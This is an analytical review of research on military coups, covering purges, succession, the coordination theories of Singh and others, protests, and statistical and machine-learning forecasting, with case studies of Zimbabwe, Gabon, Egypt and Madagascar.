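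Her results on time in office only partly support Svolik's prediction, because the pattern depended on how a dictator had come to power. Dictators who had not come to power by coup faced their highest risk of a successful coup at the start of their rule, and the risk then fell. For those who had, the risk began low and rose quickly, and after about three years they were no longer clearly safer than the others.

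A new junta could face many plots but few that succeed, which would reconcile the early safety of coup leaders with the coup trap. Collier and Hoeffler counted every plot, whereas Sudduth counted only coups that removed the ruler.

Sudduth also estimated each ruler's current coup risk and compared it with the usual level in his country. Rulers purged more often, and were more likely to remove the highest-ranking officers, when their risk was below that level. This is weaker support than it seems, because her risk estimates depend partly on how a ruler took power and how long he had held it, which her first test also used.

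If Sudduth is right, a purge is a sign that the ruler probably feels safe, but it could still make a coup more likely. Suppose that 90 secure rulers and ten insecure ones each carry out a purge, and that it doubles their risk of a coup, from 1 to 2 per cent for the secure rulers and from 15 to 30 per cent for the insecure ones. About five coups will follow the 100 purges, which is close to the 4 per cent base rate, so purges would look harmless on average even though each one had doubled the risk. To judge the danger, one would need to know whether the dismissed man's supporters could still act together.

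### Replacing the ruler or the regime

In Svolik's model, the ruler's allies want to replace him but keep the regime that gives them their positions, so their coups are reshuffling coups. In June 1970, for example, Argentina's commanders removed General Juan Carlos Onganía, another general took his place, and the junta went on governing. Libya's 1969 coup was a regime-change coup, because the officers who overthrew the king also ended the monarchy.

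Failed coups are harder to classify because researchers have to judge what the plotters would have done if they had succeeded. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* bases this judgment on the plotters' rank, ethnic group and family ties. In April 1970, for example, three Haitian coastguard ships under Colonel Octave Cayard shelled the presidential palace. The appendix classifies this as an attempted regime-change coup, partly because President François Duvalier had shut the coastguard out of power and Cayard would probably have excluded the Duvalier family. It also counts every failed attempt by junior officers against a civilian ruler as a regime-change coup, so some of the association between junior officers and regime change comes from the classification rules.

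In a list of 78 successful coups against dictatorships from 1970 to 2006, 40 (51%) were reshuffling coups and 38 were regime-change coups. Kim and Sudduth studied all 310 attempts from 1946 to 2010, of which 117 (38%) were reshuffling coups. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that reshuffling coups succeed more often. That would fit the high success rate of elite officers, who already belong to the ruling group.

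The distinction also matters for prevention, because Kim and Sudduth find that parties and legislatures deter only reshuffling coups. This follows from Svolik's account of why allies rebel. Regular meetings help allies notice when the ruler is taking too much and object together before they need to use force. For example, under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, China's top party leaders began to meet weekly and the wider Politburo monthly. But officers outside the ruling group take no part in such meetings and may resent party members' privileges.

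Kim and Sudduth estimate that having a party that supports the regime cut the yearly risk of a reshuffling coup attempt from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent. The association was stronger for parties whose leaders could disagree with the ruler about policy. Legislatures made up only of regime supporters were also associated with fewer reshuffling coups, while those with opposition members had no clear effect. These results fit the explanation that parties and legislatures reduce such coups by letting insiders restrain the ruler.

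The evidence that parties do nothing to prevent regime-change coups is weaker. Parties are estimated to reduce the odds of an attempt by about 19 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a 45 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. Kim and Sudduth argue that any effect is negligible, but they set the threshold for a meaningful effect at 80 per cent of the average risk. A party that prevented a third of regime-change coups would fall well short of that threshold but still be useful to a ruler.

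Parties may result from the balance of power as well as cause stability. Boix and Svolik argue that rulers abandon such institutions once power has shifted far enough in their favour. A party that meets regularly may therefore be a sign that the ruler's allies are still strong enough to insist on it.

### The problem of choosing an heir

As an established dictator ages, his allies have to think about what will happen to them without him. A model by Daron Acemoglu and others, which Gehlbach and colleagues describe, shows how one death can unsettle a ruling group. In the model, any faction with more power than everyone else combined can expel the others, but its members cannot make a binding promise not to turn on each other next.

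Suppose three politicians have power of 3, 4 and 5. The two weakest could expel the strongest, but the weakest will refuse because his partner would then expel him, so all three stay. If a fourth politician with power of 10 joins them, the original three, with a combined power of 12, can expel him and be safe again. If a fifth with power of 20 also joins, the others can expel him only with the fourth's help. The fourth will refuse because he would be expelled next, so all five stay.

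The reviewers suggest that the man with 20 could be Stalin and the man with 10 his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Stalin's colleagues tolerated Beria while Stalin was alive but arrested him within months of Stalin's death in 1953.

A ruler can reassure his allies by naming an heir who will keep them in their posts, which gives them less reason to seize power before someone else does. But the heir becomes a rival, since ambitious officials know whom to court and he may not want to wait. In 1970, Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father, the sultan of Oman. In 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, removed President Habib Bourguiba, who had appointed him five weeks earlier. Ben Ali was next in line under the constitution, so he could present the coup as a lawful succession. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists both takeovers as reshuffling coups.

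An heir is less dangerous to the ruler when he is surer of inheriting. With the usual payoffs, an heir for whom waiting is worth 8 will attempt a coup only if its chance of success is above 93 per cent. If the ruler dismisses him, so that waiting is worth nothing, the threshold falls back to two thirds.

Sharing power with anyone who could take over involves a similar trade-off. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, point out that an ally with his own armed men can force the ruler to keep promises, but can also use those men to overthrow the ruler. They conclude that sharing power has an ambiguous overall effect on a ruler's survival.

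A young son is often the safest heir for a ruler, because he can expect to outlive his father and so has less reason to seize the throne than a brother of the ruler's age. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this in *Delivering Stability*, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited than where the crown passed by election or to a brother. Kingdoms with that rule may have been more stable for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that a clear heir does not necessarily endanger the ruler.

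In modern republics, a ruler's son has no automatic claim to succeed him. Jason Brownlee's 2007 study of hereditary succession outside monarchies found that elites were more likely to accept a ruler's son if the ruler had created the ruling party himself. Where the party was older than the ruler, it gave elites another way to choose a leader. When Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, died in 2005, the constitution gave the post to the speaker of parliament, but the army installed Eyadéma's son Faure.

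Formal succession rules still seem to help in many countries. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found in *Countering Coups* (2017) that dictatorships with such rules had fewer coup attempts. The rules give ambitious officials a reason to wait their turn and make it harder for plotters to agree on a different successor. However, a ruler may adopt them only when his allies are already cooperating, so some of the apparent benefit may come from that cooperation.

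### Zimbabwe in 2017

In November 2017 Robert Mugabe was 93 and had governed Zimbabwe for 37 years without settling who would succeed him. One faction of his party, ZANU-PF, supported Vice-President Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had close ties to the army. Another supported Mugabe's wife, Grace.

Mugabe had dismissed an earlier vice-president, Joice Mujuru, in 2014, and no coup had followed. Her husband, a former army commander who might have rallied officers for her, had died in 2011. On 6 November 2017 Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa too. A week later the commander of the armed forces, General Constantino Chiwenga, publicly demanded an end to the purge. Troops then seized the state broadcaster and confined Mugabe to his home.

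The army denied that this was a coup, and ZANU-PF used legal procedures against Mugabe. The party replaced him with Mnangagwa as its leader on 19 November, and Mugabe resigned as president two days later as parliament began to impeach him. Chiwenga became vice-president. The takeover was still a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because soldiers had forced out the sitting president. It was also a reshuffling coup, because ZANU-PF stayed in power.

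Mugabe's long rule had not made him safe, because he was old and his allies would soon need another protector. Choosing Grace would have threatened both Mnangagwa's career and the influence of the generals who supported him. Sudduth's model assumes that the ruler knows how strong his rivals are, so it does not account for Mugabe's mistake. He had removed Mujuru without trouble and may have expected the army to accept the loss of Mnangagwa too. The ruling party did not prevent the coup, and its procedures helped the plotters complete it.

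### Gabon in 2023

Hereditary succession at first worked smoothly in Gabon. Omar Bongo died in 2009 after more than 41 years in power. The president of the senate took over temporarily, as the constitution required, and Bongo's son Ali won the election that followed. Officials who had prospered under Omar could expect to keep their positions under Ali.

Ali Bongo's stroke in October 2018 reopened the question of succession. In January 2019, while Bongo was recovering abroad, a group of junior soldiers seized the national radio station, but loyal forces defeated them within hours. His wife, Sylvia, and their son Noureddin then became more influential, which gave other members of the elite reason to fear another family succession that would leave them out.

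On 30 August 2023, shortly after the authorities declared that Ali Bongo had won a third term, officers announced on television that they had taken power. Their leader was General Brice Oligui Nguema, a former aide to Omar Bongo who commanded the Republican Guard, which protected the president. Unlike the soldiers of 2019, he controlled the force that would have had to stop him. The disputed election gave him a public justification and may have determined the timing, but it doesn't explain why the president's own guard turned on him.

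The coup in Gabon is hard to classify. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* generally treats an attempt to exclude a ruling family after a father-to-son succession as a regime-change coup, and Oligui Nguema's government imprisoned Sylvia and Noureddin Bongo. But Oligui Nguema was an insider, reportedly a relative of the Bongos, and he kept many of the old elite in office. The opposition candidate, Albert Ondo Ossa, called it a palace revolution. If he was right, Gabon's long-established ruling party failed to prevent the kind of coup that parties are supposed to deter.

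## From 2013: protest, polarization and how plotters coordinate

Unlike Oligui Nguema in Gabon, most plotters control only a small part of the army, so their fate depends on what other officers do in the first few hours. During the 2010s, researchers studied more closely how those officers choose a side and what they learn from crowds in the streets.

### Joining the winning side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to study why some coups succeed. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Most officers want to be on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect their colleagues to back, even if they dislike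 it. Singh rejected the common explanations that the side with more firepower usually wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side does, as in an election among officers.

Geddes's game between the plotters and the rest of the army has a similar structure. Singh focuses on how plotters can change what other officers expect. He argues that they should announce that they have already won, that nearly the whole army supports them and that any resistance is minor. If enough officers believe this, it comes true. Singh calls this "making a fact". A speech about the government's corruption is less useful, because an officer who agrees with it may still expect the coup to fail.

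Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little effect on which side they took. They said they thought about their own interests and felt responsible for their soldiers. If officers do not want their men to die for a lost cause, that would help explain why most coups are bloodless. But this answer is also convenient for the officers, since it is safer to admit having misjudged who would win than having opposed the winner out of political belief.

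### Rank and broadcasting

Singh found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed, which fits the later results of Albrecht and colleagues on elite officers. Singh attributes this to generals' influence over what other officers believe. In his 2016 review of *Seizing Power*, Mitchell Sutton suggests a simpler explanation, that higher-ranking officers command more force. Singh's statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because they use only two measures, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of the country's earlier coups.

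The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Orbach describes how Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament building.

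Singh's evidence on broadcasting comes from eight case studies, seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union. In April 1967 a group of Ghanaian lieutenants seized the radio station and killed Kotoka, who had led the coup against Nkrumah the year before. Singh thinks they came close to winning because they left senior officers unsure what was happening. But loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters, so The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty mattered more than the message.

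Turkey's plotters seized the state broadcaster in July 2016, but their coup failed. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that it was a mistake to have a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, because nobody knew who was behind the coup. Meanwhile, President Erdoğan spoke live on CNN Türk, which the plotters had failed to shut down, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer convince a country with many channels and social media.

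This counts against seizing the radio station as a method more than against Singh's theory. If officers can see that the president is free and calling for help, they know that the plotters have not yet won. The mutineers in Benin had the same problem in 2025, when they announced on television that they had removed a president whose guards were still resisting.

Orbach also doubts that officers' beliefs matter as little as Singh claims. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, and some senior generals sympathised with them. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put down the rebellion, which collapsed within days. The order worked partly as a signal, like King Juan Carlos's telephone calls in Spain, because every officer could predict how the others would respond. They could predict this only because they shared a belief in the emperor's authority.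 Ideology may therefore matter by determining whose orders officers expect their colleagues to obey.

### A model of the decision to join

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, turn this kind of reasoning into a model they can fit to data. A coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join, A, is at least as large as the government's strength, θ. If θ is zero or less, the government falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. In between, the result depends on how many people join. Each participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so b measures the prize relative to the loss from failure.

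If everyone knew that θ was exactly 0.6, the model could not predict the result, because each person would do best to join if all the others joined and to stay out if they all stayed out. Economists avoid this problem by using a global game, in which each person has a slightly inaccurate impression of θ and joins if the government looks weaker than some cutoff.

Consider an officer whose impression falls exactly at the cutoff. When the errors are very small, he has no idea whether most of his colleagues think the government is slightly weaker than he does or slightly stronger. To him, any share of them from none to all is equally likely to join, so the chance that at least θ of them will is 1 − θ. He is undecided when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

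(1 − θ)b = θ

Solving this for θ gives the strongest government that a coup can defeat:

θ* = b / (1 + b)

The threshold is 0.5 when b = 1 and 0.75 when b = 3, so a government with a strength of 0.6 survives in the first case and falls in the second. The larger prize makes each officer willing to accept worse odds, and each knows that it has the same effect on his colleagues. In the earlier examples, where success was worth 10 and failure −20, b is 0.5 and the threshold is one third.

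Baker and colleagues fitted the model to Cline Center data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 (7.8 per cent) had coup activity, 463 with failed coups and 376 with successful ones. That is about twice the base rate in Powell and Thyne's data, presumably because the Cline Center also counts conspiracies and self-coups. When the researchers added economic and political conditions, they had complete data for only 5,076 country-years, 398 of which had coups.

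They found that b was lower in countries that were richer, growing faster or more democratic, or that had longer-lasting regimes. They estimated that raising every country's Polity score by about seven points would have prevented about 7 per cent of the coups.

These estimates rest on strong assumptions, the most important being that an attempt happens whenever b is positive, however strong the government is. In the payoff formula, plotters don't attempt a coup if their chance of success is too low. In this model, that chance affects only how many people join an attempt already under way. Baker and colleagues report that changing the government's strength alters how many coups succeed but not how many are attempted. The number of attempts stays the same because of the assumption, so that finding isn't evidence about real plotters.

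Because they fix the cost of failure at 1, they also cannot distinguish a larger prize from a milder punishment. They treat each country-year as a separate game, so they leave out any direct effect of one coup on the next. They could not use full country fixed effects. They assume that the unmeasured influences on b and θ are unrelated to each other and normally distributed. To help separate b from θ, they assume that coup-proofing affects only the government's strength. Coup-proofing turned out to be associated with weaker governments, probably because rulers in danger do more of it.

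A fuller version of the model also estimates how accurate people's impressions are. This required a measure of participation, so the researchers assumed that more than 90 per cent of potential participants joined the coups recorded as popular and fewer than 10 per cent joined those recorded as conspiratorial. Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while all 198 conspiratorial ones failed. But the conspiratorial coups may be the cases that the Cline Center lists as conspiracies, which never became open attempts. If so, they failed by definition and are not evidence that small coups fail.

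Who takes part in a coup may matter more than how many do. Baker and colleagues treat participants as interchangeable, whereas *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models a participant's weight as coming from weapons, command and proximity, so extra people with none of these add nothing. This seems closer to real coups, in which a few hundred soldiers near the palace can matter more than thousands in distant barracks. Capozza also argues that plotters strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk, which would keep the success rate near one half even as attempts became rarer. Both models assume that plotters need other people, which might not hold if AI could replace accomplices.

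### Protests as a signal

Protesters rarely seize power themselves, but they can help the soldiers who do. An officer who privately thinks the government is finished does not know whether his colleagues agree, and asking them could get him arrested. After a large protest he has less need to ask, because he and his colleagues have all seen it and know that the others have too.

Casper and Tyson (2014) model this process in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*. Each citizen knows a little about the government, and a protest combines what they know into one public signal. Elites then react more strongly than the information alone would justify, because each expects the others to react too. A crowd that was large only because the weather was good could therefore put a government in danger. Casper and Tyson expected protests to help plotters more where the media are free to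 report them, and in their data protests and coups were more strongly linked in those countries.

Free media can also help a ruler. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* points out that informed citizens may protest to restore him after a palace coup. Crowds in Turkey did something similar when they surrounded the tanks while the coup was still under way.

Johnson and Thyne (2016), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, expected protests to have a stronger effect on coups when they were near the capital or nonviolent. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, they studied 403 coup attempts in 150 countries from 1951 to 2005. Protests near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 per cent, while those elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75 per cent and violent ones by 13 per cent.

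At a base rate of 4 per cent a year, these figures imply a coup risk of about 14 per cent with protests near the capital, 7 per cent with nonviolent protests and 4.5 per cent with violent ones. Peace Science Digest describes nonviolent protests as six times as effective as violent ones, but that compares only the increases in risk. The total risk is about one and a half times as high with nonviolent protests as with violent ones.

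Location matters because plotters usually have to take the capital, and the troops stationed there see the crowds for themselves. Nonviolence may matter because soldiers are reluctant to shoot peaceful crowds, while an attack by rioters gives them a reason to stay united. Johnson and Thyne also argue that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish a coup, because they suggest the old government had lost its legitimacy.

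Baker and colleagues found more coups in countries that had more protests the year before. They estimate that doubling the number of protests would raise the yearly risk of a coup from about 8 to 10 per cent. They found no clear sign that protests made a coup more likely to succeed once it had begun.

These findings don't prove that protests cause coups, because a food shortage or a stolen election could lead to both. Plotters and their allies may also organise the protests. According to the Baker Institute, discontented members of Sudan's transitional government arranged demonstrations in Khartoum in late 2021 calling for the army to intervene. Days later the army removed the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok.

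### Civilians who want a coup

According to the Baker Institute's article, 189 of the 242 successful military coups since 1950, or 78 per cent, had some civilian support. In most of the others, members of a junta removed their own leader. Some civilians help to start a coup, as political parties did through secret cells in the armed forces in Iraq in 1963 and Sudan in 1989. Others help the new rulers stay in power by marching for them, fighting beside them or taking jobs in their government.

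The count leaves out failed coups, so it cannot show that civilian support makes success more likely. Thompson's study of grievances had a similar gap. Some of the support also came after the plotters had won, when civilians had as much reason as officers to join the winning side.

Polarization helps explain why civilians might ask for military rule even if they expect to suffer under it. Suppose a party's supporters value army rule at −5 and government by their opponents at −2, because they hope to win the next election. They will put up with their opponents. But if they come to believe there will never be another fair election, they may value their opponents' rule at −10 and so prefer army rule.

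People who think this way may still support democracy. ADF reports that two thirds of people surveyed by the polling company Afrobarometer in 39 African countries prefer democracy to other systems, but that a growing number see military takeovers as a way to remove corrupt governments that manipulate elections.

### Egypt in 2013

Mohammed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won Egypt's presidency in June 2012 with just under 52 per cent of the vote. That November he issued a decree that barred the courts from reviewing his decisions, and many of his opponents concluded that he did not intend to give up power. A campaign called Tamarod, or "rebellion", said it had collected 22 million signatures against him, but nobody independently verified the figure. On 30 June 2013 huge crowds demanded his resignation, while his supporters held large rallies too.

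The next day the army gave Morsi 48 hours to resolve the crisis. On 3 July the defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, announced on television that the army had removed Morsi. The opposition politician Mohamed ElBaradei, the Coptic pope, the head of the Islamic institution al-Azhar and a representative of Tamarod appeared with Sisi to support the decision.

The protests probably helped Sisi more by making the coup look like a popular uprising, at home and abroad, than by coordinating the army, which he already commanded.

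The civilians who had welcomed the army soon lost their influence over it. In August security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a camp of Morsi's supporters in Cairo, and ElBaradei, by then vice-president, resigned in protest. In November the new government restricted demonstrations, and it later jailed activists who had marched against Morsi. Sisi won the presidency in 2014 with about 97 per cent of the vote. By then Egypt no longer had the competitive elections in which Morsi's opponents might have voted him out.

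Many protesters may never have wanted a coup. Albrecht and colleagues cite opinion research showing that people can reject a government without wanting the army to replace it. They also cite a study by two of them, Koehler and Albrecht, which found that coups set off by popular uprisings were less likely than other coups to lead to democracy. Generals who step in during an uprising may be trying to save the old order from the protesters.

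### Madagascar in October 2025

Protests began in Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo, on 25 September 2025 over water and power cuts. The organisers, mostly young people using the name Gen Z Madagascar, soon demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. He dismissed his government, but the protests continued. The United Nations said at least 22 people had died in the first few days.

On 11 October soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT published a video urging other troops to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the protesters in the city centre. The same unit had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009. The next day CAPSAT claimed control of all the armed forces and named a new army chief, whom the armed forces minister accepted. Part of the gendarmerie also changed sides, and Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October the National Assembly voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina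 of CAPSAT announced that the military was taking power.

These events fit Singh's theory better than the events in Egypt do. Randrianirina was a combat officer with one unit behind him, and such officers usually fail. But CAPSAT acted publicly in the capital, beside a crowd every other unit could see, and claimed to control the army before the other units had agreed. Their commanders could accept the claim or risk fighting fellow soldiers for a president who was about to leave.

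Polarization explains less in Madagascar than in Egypt, because no large group turned out to defend Rajoelina. The protesters had set out to get water, electricity and a new president, not military rule, although many cheered the soldiers when they arrived.

Coups by combat officers have a somewhat better democratic record than coups by elite officers like Sisi. In Albrecht and colleagues' data on dictatorships, a coup by combat officers roughly doubled the chance of a transition to democracy in that year or the next two, while a coup by elite officers made no clear difference. But a coup by combat officers also made it about seven times as likely that a new dictatorship would replace the old one. Madagascar had an elected president, so these figures from dictatorships are only a loose guide to its prospects.

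Randrianirina took the oath as president on 17 October and promised elections within two years. The African Union had already suspended Madagascar. On 20 October he appointed a businessman, Herintsalama Rajaonarivelo, as prime minister. Gen Z Madagascar objected that nobody had consulted them and that the new prime minister was too close to the old elite.

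## 2016 to 2026: testing the predictors together and forecasting coups

In hindsight, poverty, a history of coups and weeks of protest in the capital help explain Madagascar's 2025 coup. Kenya also had deadly protests in its capital that year, but no coup followed. Most predictors proposed since the 1960s come from studies that looked at only a few at a time. From 2016, researchers tested dozens together to find out which still mattered after accounting for the others, and whether any combination could identify the next country to have a coup.

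### Three million regressions

By 2016 scholars had proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on which ones a study should control for. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 statistical studies and found that even income per head, the most popular variable, appeared in fewer than 80 per cent of them. Many variables appeared in only one study. A factor can look important with one set of control variables and unimportant with another, so researchers may settle on the set that supports their theory. Baker and colleagues still found no standard set in 2026.

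Gassebner and colleagues dealt with this problem by extreme bounds analysis, which means running a regression with every permitted combination of control variables and checking whether the result for one factor holds up. Each regression has the form:

Coup = β₁M + β₂F + β₃Z + error

M stands for seven standard variables included in every regression: income, the previous year's growth, democracy, whether the country has ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. F is the factor under test, and β₂ is its estimated effect. Z is a set of up to three other factors from a pool of 59. To test government crises, for example, the researchers started with the standard variables alone, then added strikes, then strikes and population growth, and so on through 32,564 combinations. They did this for every factor in the pool, then repeated it with country fixed effects. They ran over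 three million regressions to test 66 factors, using their monthly data on 164 countries.

The "extreme bounds" are the lowest and highest plausible values of β₂ in any of these regressions. In the original method, a factor fails if one bound is below zero and the other is above it. With tens of thousands of regressions, a single odd result could disqualify almost any factor. Gassebner and colleagues therefore used a milder rule, under which a factor passed if more than 90 per cent of the spread of plausible values across all the regressions lay on the same side of zero.

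### Which factors passed

Slow growth and past coups passed, and so did eight of the 59 factors in the pool: government crises, purges, general strikes, political instability, repression, insecure property rights, slow population growth and few democracies in the region. Of those eight, only government crises would have passed a stricter 95 per cent rule.

Income and democracy did not reliably predict coups in the regressions, and democracy was statistically significant in only about 1 per cent of them. Military spending, the size of the army, having an officer as head of government, and dividing the armed forces to prevent coups were not reliable predictors either.

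A factor can pass the test and still have a small effect. On the average estimate, if growth were five percentage points lower, a 4 per cent yearly risk of a coup attempt would rise to about 4.9 per cent. One extra government crisis in a year would add much more, nearly seven percentage points.

The result for crises is less useful than it looks, however, because some of the crises may have followed the coup attempt. Gassebner and colleagues used the previous year's figures for growth and for democracy in the region, but apparently the same year's figures for crises, purges and strikes. Purges and strikes may also have come after the attempt, and rulers who survive one often purge the army. Their measure of political instability is flawed too, because it records how likely observers think instability is, so a country will score badly if people expect it to have a coup.

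Two results surprised the researchers. They had expected repression to deter plotters by making failure more dangerous, but more repressive governments faced more coup attempts. One possible reason is that rulers turn to repression when concessions would hurt them more, and accept some risk that it will backfire. The researchers also could not explain why faster population growth was associated with fewer coups. The only earlier study to test this relationship, on Africa in the 1960s, had found the opposite.

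The indicator for past coups did well when the researchers compared countries within a region, with 99.7 per cent of the spread on one side of zero. With country fixed effects this fell to 68 per cent, well short of a pass. The indicator is badly suited to that test because it can change only once in each country, from "never had a coup" to "has had a coup". In Bolivia, for example, it stayed the same through the country's worst decades and the 39 quiet years that followed. The time since the last coup is a better measure. Its three terms also failed individually with fixed effects, but together they were still significant in most regressions. Some evidence for a coup trap therefore remains within countries, though it is weaker than the evidence between them.

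### Why a factor can fail and still matter

Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a demanding test does not show that a factor is irrelevant. Control variables can hide an indirect effect. If democracy prevents coups by making property more secure and repression rarer, a regression that controls for property rights and repression will show little effect of democracy.

The test could also miss nonlinear effects. Powell had found the highest risk in governments between democracy and dictatorship, but Gassebner and colleagues classed every country as either a democracy or a non-democracy, which put those governments in the same category as strict dictatorships.

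In addition, they studied only whether anyone attempted a coup. Powell and De Bruin had both found that rival armed forces make coups less likely to succeed without clearly making attempts rarer, so the failure of coup-proofing in this test is what their results would predict. Londregan and Poole's finding about poverty also concerned governments that fell. The failures are best read as a warning against claiming confidently that poverty or dictatorship by itself leads people to attempt coups.

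### The IMF's forecasting model

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, used machine learning to estimate which countries were most likely to have a coup attempt in the following year (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024, *Political Fragility*). They trained their model on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, using 55 predictors, and then tested it on data from 2020 to 2022.

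The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. One tree might first separate country-years with growth below 2 per cent from the rest, then divide the slow-growing group by whether the country had a recent coup, and continue until each group contains mostly years with a coup or mostly years without one. A single tree tends to fit coincidences in past data that will not recur. The IMF team therefore built 1,000 trees, each using a random sample of the data and a random subset of predictors at each split, and averaged their predictions.

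A random forest can find thresholds and combinations that a researcher using an ordinary regression would have to specify in advance. In the IMF's results, higher income lowered the risk of a coup only up to about $2,500 per head, and faster growth lowered it only up to 5 or 6 per cent. The effect of a past coup faded substantially only after about 23 years. Weak growth raised the risk more in poor countries than in rich ones, and more still when inflation was high.

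Coups occurred in only 2.6 per cent of the country-years from 1970 to 2019, so a model that never predicted one would have been right more than 97 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore judged the model by the area under the curve, or AUC, rather than by its number of correct predictions. The curve shows how false alarms increase as a model catches more of the real coups. The area beneath it equals the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The IMF model scored 0.878, so it would rank about 88 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

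Many of those pairs are easy, though. Anyone who follows the news would rank Mali above Norway, and that counts as much in the measure as ranking Mali above Mauritania. The test was also easier than forecasting from the end of 2019 would have been. The predictions for 2021 and 2022 each used data from the year before, so Mali's coup in August 2020 could raise its predicted risk for 2021, when it had another. And the researchers built the model after the wave of coups that prompted their study, so they already knew which countries it should rank as high risk.

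### False alarms

Ten countries had coups in the test period, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk. Sixteen of those 25 had no coup, but the list was still informative, because 36 per cent of the countries on it had a coup, compared with 0.6 per cent (one of 167) of the rest.

The same list would be much less accurate as a warning for a particular year. Cebotari and colleagues count 15 coup attempts from 2020 to September 2023, or about four a year. Even if every attempt had happened in a listed country, about 21 of the 25 countries on the list would have had none in an average year.

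A model's estimate of a country's coup risk can be right even if the country has no coup. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent risk, nine of them, on average, will not have one. Checking the estimates therefore requires comparing them with what happened across many countries and years. The IMF team made this harder for outsiders by not publishing results for high-risk countries that had not had a coup, because those results were politically sensitive.

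How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do with the warning. If an embassy only updates its evacuation plan, 21 unnecessary updates a year may be acceptable if the other four are needed. False alarms are more dangerous if a president responds by dismissing generals, because that may provoke a coup.

### Why the studies disagree

A student project at the London School of Economics reached different conclusions from both studies. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes the project's two models, which were built on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. One estimates how much each variable contributes to a country's risk, and the other matches a country to the past cases it most resembles. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches were followed by coups.

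The students found that military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own.

| | Gassebner and colleagues | Cebotari and colleagues | LSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find associations that survive changes of control variables | Rank countries by next year's risk | Flag countries that need a closer look |
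| Coup data | Powell and Thyne, 1952–2011 | Powell and Thyne, 1970–2022 | Cline Center, 1980–2024 |
| Slow growth | Passed | Important | Weak |
| Low income | Failed | Important | Weak on its own |
| Past coups | Passed, but weaker within countries | Important | Important |
| Military | Spending, size and divided forces failed | Spending and size had some effect | Influence in government ranked first |

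The LSE result deserves much less weight than the other two. It comes from a short summary of student work that gives no overall accuracy figures and too little detail to repeat the analysis. Its main finding also overlaps with the effect of past coups, because soldiers who have recently seized power usually have great influence in government.

The disagreement about the military comes partly from the choice of variables. Gassebner and colleagues recorded whether the head of government was an officer, but an army can also dominate a civilian president. They did not test the broader military influence that the students ranked first, so the two results do not contradict each other.

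The students also counted a wider range of events, including the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023, neither of which their models predicted. The Cline Center (2022), whose list they used, first classed the Capitol assault as an attempted "dissident" coup, meaning one by a small group of discontents, and later added its "auto-coup" label, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol*. Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude the assault because the sitting president was not the target, so the models' low forecast for the United States is correct by their list.

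The studies also cover different periods. When the IMF team looked only at 2000 to 2019, political instability became a more important predictor, while better economic management had helped lower the average risk. A study that gives more weight to recent decades may therefore find a smaller role for the economy, even if its methods are otherwise the same.

### Predicting coups and explaining them

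The IMF model's most important predictor was the share of elderly people in the population. Countries where fewer than about 5 per cent of people were 65 or older had a higher risk of coups. Gassebner and colleagues had tested a very similar measure, the number of people over 64 relative to the working-age population, but it failed their test.

Both results can be right. Countries with few old people tend to be poor and have weak states, so age is a convenient way to sort countries by many conditions at once. But it may add little to a regression that already includes some of those conditions. The IMF result also doesn't suggest that ageing prevents coups. If a country's young people emigrated, its elderly share would rise, but its officers would have no obvious reason to become more loyal.

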